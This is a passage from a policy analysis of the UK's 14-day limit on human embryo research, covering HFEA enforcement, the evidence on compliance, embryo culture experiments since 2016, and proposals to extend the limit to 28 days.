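In 2023 the HFEA asked for "a broader and more proportionate range of regulatory enforcement powers", including the power to fine. Its members had also agreed to seek the power to issue formal written warnings, and lower thresholds for suspending a licence or adding conditions, according to an HFEA newsletter. The HFEA already sends warning letters, so it presumably wants warnings with more legal weight.

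The complaint is strongest for clinics, because suspending a clinic's licence interrupts patients' treatment. The HFEA suspended the licence of Homerton Fertility Centre in London for five months in 2024 (HFEA, *Minutes of Authority meeting*, 2025). The competition regulator, the CMA, also supports a wider range of sanctions, mainly because patients are now consumers who need protection.

Suspending a research licence delays an experiment and may waste donated embryos, but it doesn't interrupt anyone's treatment, so the HFEA can threaten it more credibly than suspending a treatment licence. Fines would still be useful for offences such as repeatedly sending in returns late, for which closing a laboratory would be too harsh. They would add little to the 14-day rule, because breaking it already carries a severe penalty.

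The HFEA needs Parliament to change the Act, but the government has not made this a priority. The government left the HFEA's proposals out of the 2026 King's Speech, where it set out its planned legislation, according to the HFEA's *Authority papers* (2026).

### Control through the supply of embryos

A scientist who wanted to break the rules would need embryos, which are hard to get without involving other people. Donors consent to a named project, so their clinic has to be working with that project. Each of the 12 or so clinics that recruit donors could lose its own licence if it supplied embryos improperly.

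The transfer also leaves records at both the clinic and the laboratory. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines traceability as being able to locate an embryo at every step and to identify its donors and anyone who has handled it. Inspectors can compare the clinic's record of what it sent with the laboratory's record of what it received. When one of Niakan's reviewers worried that too few embryos survived thawing, inspectors raised this during an inspection of the clinic that had supplied them.

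The fall in donations has made embryos easier to track. An inspector could realistically follow all 675 embryos donated in 2019, but following the 17,000 or so donated in 2004 would have been a huge job. People can copy software without anyone's help, so a regulator of brain emulation would have to look for something else in similarly limited supply to track.

Control of supply lets the HFEA know how many embryos a laboratory has but not how long the laboratory keeps them. It also works less well against a clinic that breaks the rules itself, since a clinic already has embryos and incubators.

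The drawback is a shortage of embryos for research. Two busy laboratories could have used almost all of those donated in 2019. Roughly 90% of clinics don't recruit donors, and their patients may have no practical way to donate. It is hard to say how much research the shortage has prevented. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found that the number of published British studies rose steadily while donations fell, but it has not found a clear explanation.

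The HFEA wants Parliament to let patients consent to "research embryo banking". A patient could then donate an embryo to a bank without choosing a project, and the bank could hold it until there was a suitable project. In an HFEA newsletter, the regulator's scientific advisers have also urged closer collaboration between clinics and laboratories, which would not require a change in the law.

Banking embryos need not weaken enforcement if every bank has to hold a licence and record where each embryo goes. Inspectors might find it easier to check a few banks than many separate arrangements between clinics and laboratories. Donors, however, would have less control over how their embryos are used. Someone who is happy to help research on miscarriage may object to gene editing, so donors who gave general consent would need to trust the bank or be allowed to set conditions.

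### What a clean record can prove

There seems to be no publicly known case of a British laboratory breaking the 14-day rule. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence of compliance than it sounds.

For the HFEA's first 25 years, nobody could grow a human embryo for close to 14 days, so the clean record from that period is almost no evidence of whether scientists would have obeyed the limit. Even now, most licensed projects stop well before day 14. The Nuffield Council's reviews found no published study that went past 14 days in countries where the law might allow it. British law can't explain why scientists in those countries have stopped, but technical difficulty and professional norms might.

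Deterrence probably matters too. A scientist who broke the rule would risk prison and their career for a little more data, and could hardly publish that data without revealing the embryo's age. This may be a better safeguard than inspection, at least for university scientists, who need to publish. It would do less to deter a company that kept its results secret, or a laboratory that accidentally let an embryo grow past 14 days and chose not to report it.

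An HFEA inspector who spends a day in a laboratory every year or two is very unlikely to see an embryo that has been kept a day past the 14-day limit. To find out about a breach that nobody published, the HFEA therefore depends on the log, which the laboratory writes itself, and on staff who are willing to report their colleagues.

The HFEA does find problems at fertility clinics. According to its annual report, concerns raised through inspections, whistleblowers and other routes led it to monitor several clinics more closely in 2023/24 and suspend one of them. It also dealt with 68 complex complaints from patients and 774 incidents at clinics that year. But no patient is waiting for news of an embryo in a research laboratory, so the HFEA's success with clinics is only a rough guide to what it would notice in research.

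Frequent breaches would be hard to hide because they would involve many embryos and several members of staff, but the clean record can't rule out an occasional overrun, which would be much easier to conceal. To get better evidence, the HFEA could make unannounced visits to the few laboratories that grow embryos almost to the limit, arriving on an embryo's last permitted day and comparing the log with what is in the incubator.

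## Whether the limit held once embryos could be grown to it

When Parliament passed the HFE Act, no scientist knew how to grow a human embryo in the laboratory past the 14-day limit. Ordinary methods kept embryos alive only to day 6 or 7, according to *Mechanisms of human embryo development*. Xue and Shang (2022), in *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, write that nobody had kept one alive for more than nine days before 2016. Most experiments ended after three to five days, so the rule did not stop any project in its first 25 years.

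### Two laboratories get past implantation

The method that changed this came from work on mice. In 2012 Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's group at Cambridge wanted to watch how a mouse embryo acquires a front and a back, which happens out of sight while the embryo burrows into the uterus. Morris, a member of the group, describes their method in *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* (2017). They fed the embryos serum from human umbilical cords and gave them a soft, collagen-coated gel to settle on. About 80% attached, and around half of those took on the right shape. The group later switched to plastic dishes made for microscopes, and replaced the serum, which varied from batch to batch, with a manufactured substitute and some hormones.

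The group then tried the method on human embryos. Early on, they taught it to Alessia Deglincerti of Rockefeller University in New York so that a second laboratory could check the results. The two teams published on the same day in May 2016.

*Self-organisation of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues* (Shahbazi, Jedrusik and colleagues, 2016) describes the Cambridge experiments. The team thawed embryos left over from IVF, removed the outer shell with acid and put each embryo in a dish of nutrients, which they replaced with a second mixture after two days. By the end of day 7 the embryo had collapsed and stuck to the dish. It then kept growing without any cells from a womb.

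The team followed five embryos to day 12 or 13, and three developed correctly. Most of the detailed evidence came from 59 embryos that they preserved and stained at various points up to day 11. Only 29 still had the cells that form the body, and only nine had organised those cells around a cavity, as a normal embryo does. Another 20 embryos grew in low oxygen, which many IVF clinics now prefer for the first week, and all 20 lost those cells.

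The work took place under three HFEA licences, including the one for Niakan's project at the Crick. Shahbazi and colleagues stopped at day 13 and gave the 14-day limit as their reason.

*Self-organization of the in vitro attached human embryo* (Deglincerti, Croft and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at Rockefeller thawed 91 embryos. Sixty-four attached to the dish, and 26 of those had a normal size and shape. By day 10 they had formed two cavities with a flat, two-layered disc between them, from which the body would develop. In the two embryos the team examined at day 12, the cavities were still there but seemed to have collapsed. The team ended the experiment at day 14, in line with international guidelines. Eight embryos were left by then, and none still resembled an embryo of that age in the womb, which the team attributed to the flat dish.

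The Nuffield Council on Bioethics published two briefings in November 2025 that disagree about how far these experiments went. Its science briefing gives 12 to 13 days, while its ethics briefing gives 14 for both teams. According to the original papers, Cambridge stopped at day 13 and Rockefeller at day 14, but neither had a recognisably normal embryo after day 13. In Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development*, the team's leader, Ali Brivanlou, claimed only that development had been normal for at least the first 12 days.

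The difference of a day or two affects how much credit the rule deserves. *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule* attributes the decision to stop the experiments to ethics, not to any technical obstacle. That may be right for Cambridge, but the Rockefeller embryos were no longer informative by the time the team reached the limit. The ethics briefing infers that scientists have probably been able to go past day 14 for almost ten years. Perhaps they could have kept some cells alive that long, but the 2016 results give no reason to think the embryos would have been worth studying.

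Embryologists count from day 0, so day 13, when the Cambridge experiment ended, was the last lawful day in Britain. The Rockefeller experiment ended on day 14, which would have been a day too late under British law, but no American law forbade it.

### From a flat dish to an artificial womb lining

In 2020 a Chinese team let embryos float until day 9 and then embedded them in a dilute protein gel, so that they could grow in three dimensions rather than flat on a dish. With the best recipe, 4 of 17 embryos developed normally to day 14, compared with 2 of 20 without any gel and 1 of 33 with a thick layer of gel underneath.

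These embryos came closer to forming the primitive streak than any cultured before them. At day 14 some cells had begun to leave the disc, as they do when gastrulation starts, and the team described the result as the streak's "anlage", or first rudiment. They also looked for signs of nerve tissue, found none, and cited this as evidence that they had respected the international limit.

Nerve tissue is an odd thing to test for, because the limit refers to the primitive streak, which forms earlier. The Chinese rule, as Xue and Shang describe it, allows 14 days from fertilisation, and the team kept to that. The embryos were a day over the limit by the British count, and a British inspector would also have had to decide whether the rudiment of a streak counted as one. The Warnock Committee wanted a number of days partly to avoid such arguments.

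The 14-day rule covers only human embryos, so scientists have been able to grow monkey embryos for much longer. *Current status of embryo models created from pluripotent stem cells* reports that in 2019 two teams grew cynomolgus monkey embryos to day 20, through gastrulation. By 2023 the record was about 27 days, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. British scientists are allowed to do such work under a Home Office licence for animal research.

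The monkey experiments are the best evidence that a human embryo could survive past day 14 in the lab. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) concludes from the earlier monkey experiments that this should be technically feasible. The Nuffield Council is more cautious. It says the monkey methods are not yet efficient or reliable, partly because it is hard to get the embryo and its supporting tissues to grow together. Human embryos also implant differently from monkey embryos, so the same methods might not work on them.

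The human embryos grown in 2016 and 2020 had no contact with womb tissue. When the first results came out, the Progress Educational Trust reported that older embryos would need a mix of hormones and nutrients from the mother that nobody had yet identified. The Trust describes three studies from the end of 2025 that partly supplied this mix by growing human embryos with tissue from the womb lining.

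In *Modeling human embryo implantation in vitro* (2025), one of the three, Molè and colleagues rebuilt the upper part of the womb lining, including its surface, glands and supporting tissue. Embryos implanted in it and produced some of the more advanced structures of the early placenta. At day 14 the team measured which genes were active in individual cells where the embryo met the lining, and used this to predict the signals passing between them. When they blocked some of those signals, the placental tissue grew abnormally.

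IIS La Fe, a Spanish partner in the research, says the work was the first to reproduce human implantation outside the womb up to day 14, which it calls the legal limit. The research relied on donated embryos, and the Babraham Institute (2025), which took part, hopes it will help explain infertility and disorders of pregnancy. Separately, scientists in Barcelona have filmed a human embryo implanting in synthetic tissue, in real time and in three dimensions, according to Scientific American.

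The embryos grown at Rockefeller in 2016 had lost their normal form by day 14, whereas Molè and colleagues could still study theirs in detail at that age. Nobody has reported what happens to an embryo in one of these linings on day 15, but a scientist who stops at the limit now gives up more possible research than one who stopped there in 2016.

### How the rule binds outside Britain

In most countries that allow embryo research, scientists must stop at 14 days, but where that obligation comes from varies. The table gives one country as an example of each of the main arrangements described by Matthews and colleagues and by Xue and Shang.

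| Source of the limit | Example | May a scientist keep an embryo to day 16? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Canada | No |
| Government ethics guidelines | China | No, but the guidelines have little legal force |
| Funding rules and professional guidelines | United States | Yes, with private money |
| Regulation with no fixed number of days | Israel | Possibly |
| Ban on all embryo research | Germany | No, and not to day 2 either |

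China's health and science ministries set a 14-day limit in their 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem cells. Xue and Shang complain that the guidelines largely repeat Western principles and do not explain how to put them into practice. They want rules with more legal force and penalties for breaking them. Matthews and colleagues add that China has no national authority overseeing embryo research, so it has no equivalent of an HFEA inspector.

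The American funding rule covers embryos of any age, so it makes the field smaller but gives a privately funded scientist no reason to stop at day 14 instead of day 16.

Little formal control remained over the Rockefeller experiment. A foundation and the university's private funds paid for it. The university's review board approved it, but a committee that oversees stem cell research decided that its own approval was not needed because the team was not making or using stem cells. The 14-day limit came from guidelines by the US National Academies and the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which the team could have ignored without breaking any federal law.

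### Has anyone gone past day 14?

Matthews and colleagues wrote in 2021 that scientists seemed to respect the limit whatever its legal status in their country, though this was an impression and they did not count anything. Two more systematic reviews, which the Nuffield Council commissioned in early 2025, found no study in which anyone had grown a human embryo past 14 days, even in places that might allow it.

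The British review covered the published literature since 1990 and public information about current projects, but the international one covered only a sample of papers published since 2017, so it could have missed a study. Both reviews predate the experiments with womb linings.

The reviews are unlikely to have missed a published paper that reported crossing the limit. The first human embryo to reach day 16 in a dish would have made headlines, as the 2016 experiments did, and rival scientists would have had good reason to point it out. Unpublished work is a more serious gap, since even a university laboratory might not report embryos that died on day 15. The reviews are therefore good evidence that nobody has openly crossed the limit, but they provide almost no evidence about private attempts.

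It is also unclear how many laboratories could lawfully have grown embryos past day 14. To do so, a laboratory needs the skill, a supply of good embryos, and a location in a country that permits it. *Early human development and stem cell-based human embryo models*, a 2024 review, describes the 2016 method as widely used and much refined, so the skill is no longer confined to two teams. But if only a handful of laboratories meet all three conditions, it is less surprising that none has done it.

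### Why they stopped

The law is enough to explain why researchers kept to the limit in Britain, Canada and other countries with a statute, but not why they did so at Rockefeller, in the United States. These laws may still have some influence abroad, because embryo researchers often work in international teams. Matthews and colleagues expect that if countries adopt different limits, scientists will find it harder to collaborate, present their work and publish abroad. An American researcher with a British partner therefore has a reason to follow the British rule.

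Journals and funders probably matter for the same reason. The papers from Cambridge, Rockefeller and China all include a statement that the team kept to the limit, which suggests the researchers expected editors and reviewers to look for one. None of these sources describes a journal rejecting a paper because the embryos were too old, perhaps because no editor has needed to.

Poor survival explains much of the restraint between 2016 and 2020, when embryos were in bad condition by day 14, but it has been a weaker explanation since then. The shortage of embryos still matters, because so many fail in culture. At the Chinese team's best rate of 4 in 17, a scientist would need about 43 good blastocysts to get ten normal embryos to day 14, and more to get ten to day 16. A busy laboratory could find that many, but it would have to use them on one risky experiment when there are safer ones to do.

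Clark and colleagues point out that scientists have only recently been able to study the second week of development, and that there is still a lot to learn between days 7 and 14. Scientists can also study the third week without breaking the 14-day rule, by using monkeys or embryo models. They may therefore be less tempted to break it than campaigners on both sides assume.

Fear of a backlash is the hardest explanation to test. Robin Lovell-Badge, a geneticist at the Crick, told Progress Educational Trust in 2016 that proposing a longer limit "might be opening a can of worms" and that scientists should not settle the question alone. Matthews and colleagues report a related argument for keeping the rule, which is that if scientists drop it as soon as it gets in their way, the public may conclude that they cannot be trusted to keep to any compromise. A scientist who went first would also put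 at risk the work of colleagues who review their papers and grant applications, since an angry legislature might restrict the whole field.

The 2021 international guidelines provided a partial test of these explanations, because they stopped prohibiting the culture of embryos past 14 days. If the guidelines alone had been holding scientists back, someone in a permissive country might have gone ahead soon afterwards. The Nuffield reviews found no one who had by early 2025. The test is only partial because the guidelines still make such research conditional on broad public support, permission under local rules and a specialised review of each project.

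Most likely, the law held scientists back in most countries, and until about 2020 the embryos were in too poor a state for a breach to be worthwhile anywhere. Since then, in the few places without a legal limit, the main restraint has probably been the expected reaction of journals, funders and colleagues, though the evidence for this is thin. It would help to interview the scientists who run these laboratories, and especially to ask what they would do on day 14 if they were sure that nobody would object.

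### Three meanings of "held"

People who call the 14-day rule a success often say that it has held. They may mean that nobody has crossed the limit, that the law has not changed, or that people still accept the reasons for it. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

Probably no published research has grown human embryos beyond 14 days after fertilisation, but some has exceeded the slightly stricter limit in Britain's HFE Act, which sets an earlier last day and a separate test for the primitive streak. By the Act's count, the Rockefeller and Chinese teams both kept embryos a day too long, and the Chinese embryos may also have failed the streak test. Neither team was subject to British law, so neither broke it, but a British inspector would have had to stop the work.

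British law still sets the limit at 14 days. In 2008 Parliament adjusted when the 14 days begin but kept the length the same. That was eight years before anyone came near the limit, so keeping it did not yet restrict research. The limit has stayed in force since 2016 without Parliament deciding afresh that it is right. The international guidelines, which never had the force of law, have been relaxed, though China Daily's *Chinese researchers develop world-first human embryo model for organ growth* (2026) still says they prohibit growing intact embryos beyond 14 days.

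The evidence is weakest on whether people still accept the reasons for the limit, and some of it suggests that they do not. Most of the panel of scientists and ethicists behind the 2021 guidelines favoured a longer limit, although some members disagreed. Clark and colleagues call the rule "somewhat arbitrary", but accept that it marks a clear stage of development. The panel did not represent society as a whole, since several members, including Brivanlou and Niakan, study human embryos for a living. Self-interest does not always decide a scientist's view, though. Zernicka-Goetz, whose laboratory developed the method, has said that the limit should not change without more rigorous debate.

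One of the original reasons for the limit is also weaker now. The safety margin that the Warnock Committee left before the nervous system starts to form may be wider than it thought, because the 16-to-19-day-old embryo that Tyser and colleagues examined had no nerve tissue yet. Xue and Shang think this finding could fundamentally alter the rule. That seems too strong, because the argument from twinning does not depend on when nerve tissue forms. But anyone who cares only about pain now has slightly less reason to stop at day 14.

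The general public's view is harder to establish. Xue and Shang believe that people in China would not strongly oppose a longer limit, and tentatively suggest that this is because few hold firm religious beliefs about embryos. Clark and colleagues warn against assuming that the public anywhere will support an extension. In Britain, the Nuffield Council has been running a public dialogue to find out what people think.

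Compliance with the limit is no substitute for that evidence, because scientists can keep to a limit they want moved. Most of the 2021 panel wanted a longer limit, and there is no sign that any of its members had grown embryos past day 14.

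## Whether to move the limit to 28 days

Only Parliament can lengthen the 14-day limit. The HFEA can recommend a longer one, but supporters need a government that will find time for a Bill, and then a majority in both Houses.

Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, suggested a quicker route in the Lords in June 2026, which was to let ministers extend the limit by statutory instrument (Hansard, 2026). Parliament would amend the Act once, and any later extension would need only a short debate and a vote to accept or reject it.

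### Proposals since 2021

The international guidelines changed first. The ISSCR sorts research into categories by how much scrutiny it needs, and until 2021 it listed growing a human embryo past 14 days as prohibited. That year it moved the work into the category of research allowed after a specialised review. The guidelines, as quoted in the HFEA's board papers (HFEA, 2024), require broad public support and permission under local rules. Reviewers must also decide whether the aims need and justify the extra time, and scientists must use as few embryos as they can.

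The society set no new maximum, so a proposal to stop at day 16 and one to stop at day 40 would go through the same review. *Weekly reads* (2025), a blog post by a long-standing member of the society, calls this "unnecessarily risky". The criticism seems fair, because without a maximum, reviewers have to decide for themselves how far an embryo may develop. It is also unclear who would decide whether public support was broad enough.

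The HFEA included the 14-day limit in its 2023 proposals for reforming the Act and settled the details a year later. In October 2024, its scientific advisers agreed that there was a case for going past 14 days. They wanted some upper limit but did not recommend a number of days. One thought the discussion premature because scientists could still learn a good deal from monkey embryos and from human embryos less than 14 days old.

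The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record that a "clear majority" of the board voted to recommend a longer limit. Members chose 28 days as the new fixed maximum to propose. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation at the Progress Educational Trust's annual conference.

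Under the board's plan, a project that stopped by day 14 would need the same licence as now. One that went further would have to meet additional criteria and name its own limit, which would have to be the shortest the research needed. A team that wanted to see how the first heart tube forms, around the middle of the third week, might ask for 20 days. The HFEA could not give it 28 just because the law allowed that, and the team would need a new decision to continue to day 24.

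The board has not yet written the extra criteria. Project limits would probably rise over the years as approvals became precedents, but they could not exceed 28 days without Parliament's approval.

In 2025, *Nature* published a plan for the same limit. De Los Angeles, Benvenisty and colleagues describe it in *Human embryo research* as a road map for extending embryo culture responsibly. Two of the plan's 18 authors, Robin Lovell-Badge and Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, had earlier urged caution about changing the limit. The reasoning, according to passages quoted in Briefly's *Human embryo research*, is that culture to day 28 would reveal important stages of development that come before neurons and sensation, and that the closing of the neural tube would give scientists a visible place to stop.

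### Proposals abroad

Several other countries have received similar advice, which the HFEA summarised for its board. In October 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit, with a national committee to approve each project that went past day 14. The Dutch government then changed, and by November 2024 the new one had not acted on the report.

In May 2024, nine of the 15 members of Norway's Biotechnology Advisory Board wanted to extend the limit to the end of day 28, with exemptions beyond that for special cases. Five wanted to keep the 14-day limit, but three of them would have allowed individual projects to continue to day 28. In April 2024, Sweden's National Council on Medical Ethics had asked its government to look into a longer limit, without specifying how long. A few researchers in China have called for a change, but nobody there has made a formal proposal.

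France's Biomedicine Agency received the opposite advice from its advisory council, which said in 2023 that the limit for embryos should stay at 14 days because scientists would be able to grow embryo models to the equivalent of day 28. The question may come up again soon, since in June 2026 French MPs held a hearing on revising the country's bioethics law (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Jean-François Delfraissy*, 2026).

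Britain would therefore be among the first countries to put a 28-day limit into law if it acted soon. The HFEA's paper warns that British scientists may otherwise move abroad, but there is not much danger of that yet. Privately funded scientists in the United States can already grow embryos past 14 days, and there is no sign that they have done so or that British scientists have moved there to try.

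### What scientists hope to learn

Scientists call days 14 to 28 a "black box" because they have been able to observe so little of them. During these two weeks the embryo forms its three layers, the beginnings of limbs, a neural tube and a heart tube that starts to pump. According to the HFEA, many miscarriages happen and many congenital conditions begin in this period. From about day 21, when organs start to form, the embryo is most sensitive to teratogens, which are drugs and other substances that cause birth defects.

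Researchers could watch a neural tube fail to close in a living embryo, or expose a developing heart to a suspect drug, and look for the cause of the damage. The HFEA's paper also lists skeletal abnormalities and certain cancers among the conditions that might begin in these weeks. Researchers could use their observations as a benchmark for judging the safety of gene editing, mitochondrial donation, and eggs and sperm grown from stem cells.

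The HFEA cites IVF as evidence that embryo research is useful. The share of fresh embryos transferred to patients aged 18 to 34 that led to a pregnancy rose from 11% in 1991 to 42% in 2022, and embryo research accounts for some of that rise. But clinics handle embryos during the first week, so they can apply discoveries about that week almost directly. Nobody treats an embryo in its fourth week, so discoveries about days 15 to 28 would have to help less directly, for instance through a screening test early in pregnancy or a warning about a drug.

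The placenta is one of the more promising subjects for research beyond day 14. Pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure), poor growth and stillbirth appear late in pregnancy, but scientists suspect they start with errors in the placenta between about days 14 and 42. A 28-day limit would let scientists study only the first half of that period. The HFEA's paper says that after day 28 they can use tissue from terminations and miscarriages for other research, but not to study how the placenta develops. So 28 days is too short if the placenta is the main reason for extending the limit.

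A longer limit might also help research that stays within 14 days. The Progress Educational Trust, which supports the change, says that scientists avoid projects that come near day 14 because permission and funding are harder to get. It doesn't say how many projects have been abandoned, and a few British projects do run to day 13 or 14, so the limit has not deterred everyone.

### Why 28?

A new limit needs a reason of its own, and supporters of 28 days have offered several.

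The closing of the neural tube near day 28 would give an inspector something to look for, as the primitive streak does now. But the HFEA's advisers pointed out that nobody has grown a human embryo that far, so nobody knows whether the tube would close in a dish as it does in the womb. The number of days would also matter more than it does under the present rule, because the tube never closes in some of the embryos that scientists most want to study, and a rule based only on closure would set no legal limit for them. The board's recorded decision gives only the number of days. If Parliament kept the form of the existing rule, it would ban keeping an embryo after the tube closes or after 28 days, whichever comes first.

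If Parliament replaced 14 with 28 and kept the Act's way of counting, the last lawful day would be what embryologists call day 27.

Tissue from terminations and miscarriages provides a different kind of reason, one for *stopping* at day 28. Such tissue is extremely rare before then, but from about day 28 scientists can use it to study many organs, so they have less need to grow embryos for research.

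According to the HFEA's paper, the cells in an embryo at 17 or 28 days are only the forerunners of a nervous system, and coordinated signals between nerves outside the brain do not appear until around 20 weeks. That answers people who fear that a 28-day embryo could suffer pain, but it may not reassure people who mind what the embryo looks like. The paper also says that the cells of a 28-day embryo cannot be considered a heart, while its timeline shows a heart tube starting to pump before day 28. Both statements are defensible, but an MP who had heard only the first might feel misled on learning the second.

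A 28-day limit would be at least as easy to understand as a 14-day one. Warnock liked her committee's number because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*).

### Reasons to stay at 14

Most discoveries from embryo research concern the first seven days, and scientists have hardly begun to study the second week. It would be reasonable to ask them to use the time they already have before giving them more. The HFEA's paper argues that studying earlier embryos can't replace studying later ones, because nobody can find out how a heart forms from an embryo that has not begun to make one. This is true, but it doesn't explain why Parliament should act now. A delay of five years would do little harm if nobody can yet keep an embryo in good condition much past day 14.

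Some of what scientists saw in embryos grown past day 14 might also be an artefact of the culture. In embryos grown to day 12 or 13, most of the expected types of cell appear, but some cluster differently from those in the womb. These cells might be abnormal, at a passing stage, or responding to the dish. Newer methods have narrowed the difference, and monkey embryos have gone through the equivalent stages in culture. Even so, if an embryo's heart developed badly on day 20, a scientist would need to tell whether the cause was a genetic fault or the culture medium. Comparing the embryo with the few preserved specimens from the third and fourth weeks would help, but a sceptic can fairly object that some of the research past day 14 would be about how to culture embryos for that long.

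Embryo models might make the longer limit unnecessary, as the French advisory council implied. But scientists need real embryos to check whether a model is accurate, and they have very few from days 15 to 28. One compromise would be to allow a small number of embryos past day 14 only to check models, and then to rely on the models. The HFEA's plan could accommodate this because the board wants a reason for every project that goes past day 14, but the board has not limited the reasons to checking models.

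Some people object to all embryo research because they think an embryo has full moral status from fertilisation. For them, destroying an embryo on day 28 is wrong for the same reason as destroying it on day 3, so the length of the limit matters less. They might still oppose an extension because many embryos die in culture, so experiments lasting to the fourth week would use up large numbers.

People who accepted the 14-day limit as a compromise may have more reason to object to moving it. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who has three children after fertility treatment including several cycles of IVF, told the Lords in June 2026 that research on days 14 to 28 might well lead to treatments. But she opposed it because "individuation and identity are significant to moral status", according to Hansard. This is the twinning argument, that the embryo has become one individual by day 14.

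Her objection shows that two of the original reasons for the 14-day limit, pain and individuality, now support different limits. In 1984 both supported a limit at roughly the same day, so the Warnock Committee did not have to choose between them. The evidence about pain would now allow a limit of 28 days, but the argument from individuality would not, and no discovery since 1984 has weakened that argument. To extend the limit, Parliament would have to decide that individuality matters less than the committee's report suggested, or that the possible benefits outweigh it.

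In a public dialogue in 2023, some people wanted donors to have a say in how long scientists could keep their embryos. Donors would have that say under the present consent rules. If Parliament also allowed embryo banks, a patient who gave general consent might not know that scientists could use their embryo in a 28-day experiment, so a bank could ask donors to choose a limit of 14 or 28 days.

### A limit that moves when scientists reach it

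Some respondents to the HFEA's public consultation warned of a "slippery slope", in which Parliament keeps extending the limit until it approaches the age at which a foetus can survive outside the womb. A sharper form of the objection is that a limit does not restrict research if people move it as soon as it gets in their way.

The timing lends this some support. In a statement for the HFEA, Thompson cites scientists' growing ability to keep embryos alive past 14 days as a reason for change. The moral considerations have changed much less. Newer evidence on when nerve tissue forms might justify extending the limit by a few days, but hardly by another fourteen.

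The first reply is that the limit has already constrained research. The Cambridge team cited it when they ended their experiment in 2016, and it still binds British scientists ten years later. If the limit had been a sham, Parliament would have moved it in 2016 or 2017, though it has stayed in place partly because governments had other things to do.

Supporters can also say that the 14-day limit was always a compromise between respect for embryos and the benefits of research. In 1984, research on the third and fourth weeks offered no benefits to weigh, because nobody could study embryos at that stage. Now it may, so it is reasonable to reconsider the compromise. The weakness of this reply is that it would justify extending a 28-day limit equally well, because there will also be something to learn from day 29.

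A 28-day limit therefore needs a reason that will still justify stopping there once laboratories can grow embryos for that long. The best candidate is that researchers can study later development in tissue from terminations, which makes a further extension less useful, except for research on the placenta. The closing of the neural tube is easy to see, but so are later events. The HFEA's advisers discussed several between about the fifth and seventh weeks, including the stage at which a scan can pick up a heartbeat. A limit based on when an embryo could feel pain could be much later. The Nuffield Council has already proposed the equivalent of 56 days as a temporary backstop for embryo models, and the Norwegian majority wanted exemptions past day 28 before anyone had grown an embryo to day 15.

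How Parliament changes the limit may matter as much as the number of days it chooses. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun and colleagues have argued in *Science* for going past 14 days cautiously and in steps, according to BioEdge's *Another team of researchers calls for the 14-day limit on embryo experimentation*. The HFEA's advisers thought that small increases by secondary legislation might be a good way to do this, and Deech's proposal would make that possible. This is a sensible way to manage scientific risk, because each step shows whether the next is worth taking. But it also closely fits the description of a slippery slope, because each regulation would add only a few days and MPs would never have to vote on the whole increase.

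The HFEA's board avoided most of this problem by recommending one fixed number. The Act would set the ceiling, and scientists could still proceed in steps because each project would have its own limit within it. Like the 14-day limit when it was introduced, a 28-day limit would be well beyond what any laboratory can do, and MPs would face the same objection again if scientists ever reached it. The objection is a good reason to state in advance why the new limit is 28 and to make any later change as difficult as this one, but it does not prove that Parliament should keep 14 days for ever.

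### What the public thinks

Two of the four British studies on the question are opinion polls. One is a 2017 YouGov poll for the BBC, which the Progress Educational Trust cites as a sign that people are open to an extension. A poll like this mostly records first reactions, since few people have had reason to think about the third week of development.

Ipsos ran a survey for the trust in 2022. The figures that the HFEA gave its board are about embryo research in general:

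| View of embryo research | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly support | 14% |
| Tend to support | 27% |
| Neither support nor oppose | 24% |
| Tend to oppose | 10% |
| Strongly oppose | 8% |
| Don't know | 13% |
| Would not answer | 3% |

Supporters of embryo research outnumber opponents by more than two to one, but they are still a minority. The table also doesn't measure support for a 28-day limit. Someone who supports embryo research because it stops at 14 days would still count as a supporter in this survey.

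The 2023 dialogue covered the limit directly. The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a group of researchers in the field, ran it with Sciencewise, a publicly funded programme for involving people in decisions about science. The organisers chose 70 participants from across Britain, aiming for a representative group. A majority supported extending the limit in some form, provided that regulation stayed strict, that the research might lead to real benefits such as fewer repeated miscarriages, and that the public had a part in the decision. Some saw no important ethical difference between day 14 and day 28. A minority opposed the change or were unsure, because they doubted the benefits, worried about pain, or rejected embryo research altogether.

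A dialogue shows what people think after they have had time to learn and argue, which is more useful to Parliament than a poll. But this one had only 70 participants, so the size of the majority means little, and the organisers included scientists who would gain from a longer limit. The most reliable result is probably the set of conditions that participants attached, which closely resemble what the HFEA's board later recommended.

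The largest exercise was the 2026 Citizens' Summit, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced in February with more than 100 people due to take part (*Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'*, 2026). The council describes them as broadly representative of the country. It also held local conversations with groups that medical research often leaves out.

Participants considered three possible futures for the rule, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics dramatised in nine short audio scenes. In one, a Christian father and his daughter disagree about embryo research at the kitchen table. In another, a woman talks to her aunt, a doctor, about research into repeated miscarriage. The council's *Public dialogue* makes the scenes available online. Stories may help people imagine how a policy would affect someone, but a sympathetic character can also sway them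 more than an argument would.

The results are not yet public. The evidence so far suggests that many people in Britain would accept a longer limit with strict controls, and that few have firm views. This is not the "broad public support" that the international guidelines require.

### The Nuffield Council's reviews

After embryos first survived to day 12 or 13 in 2016, the council held a workshop on the limit and published a collection of views, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

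The current review, which began in early 2025, is much bigger. Wellcome, a charity that also funds biomedical research, is paying for it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics planned four phases, covering science, ethics, public dialogue and finally policy options. The Council published two briefings in November 2025, and in the one on ethics it sets out the arguments without choosing between them.

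The council first promised its final report for the middle of 2026, then for the autumn, and appears not to have published it by early December. The report may not give a verdict, because the council says that its aim is "not to advocate for a particular outcome" but to give the government evidence and explain what each option would involve. That will be useful to ministers who want to act, but it will not oblige them to do so.

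### The government's position

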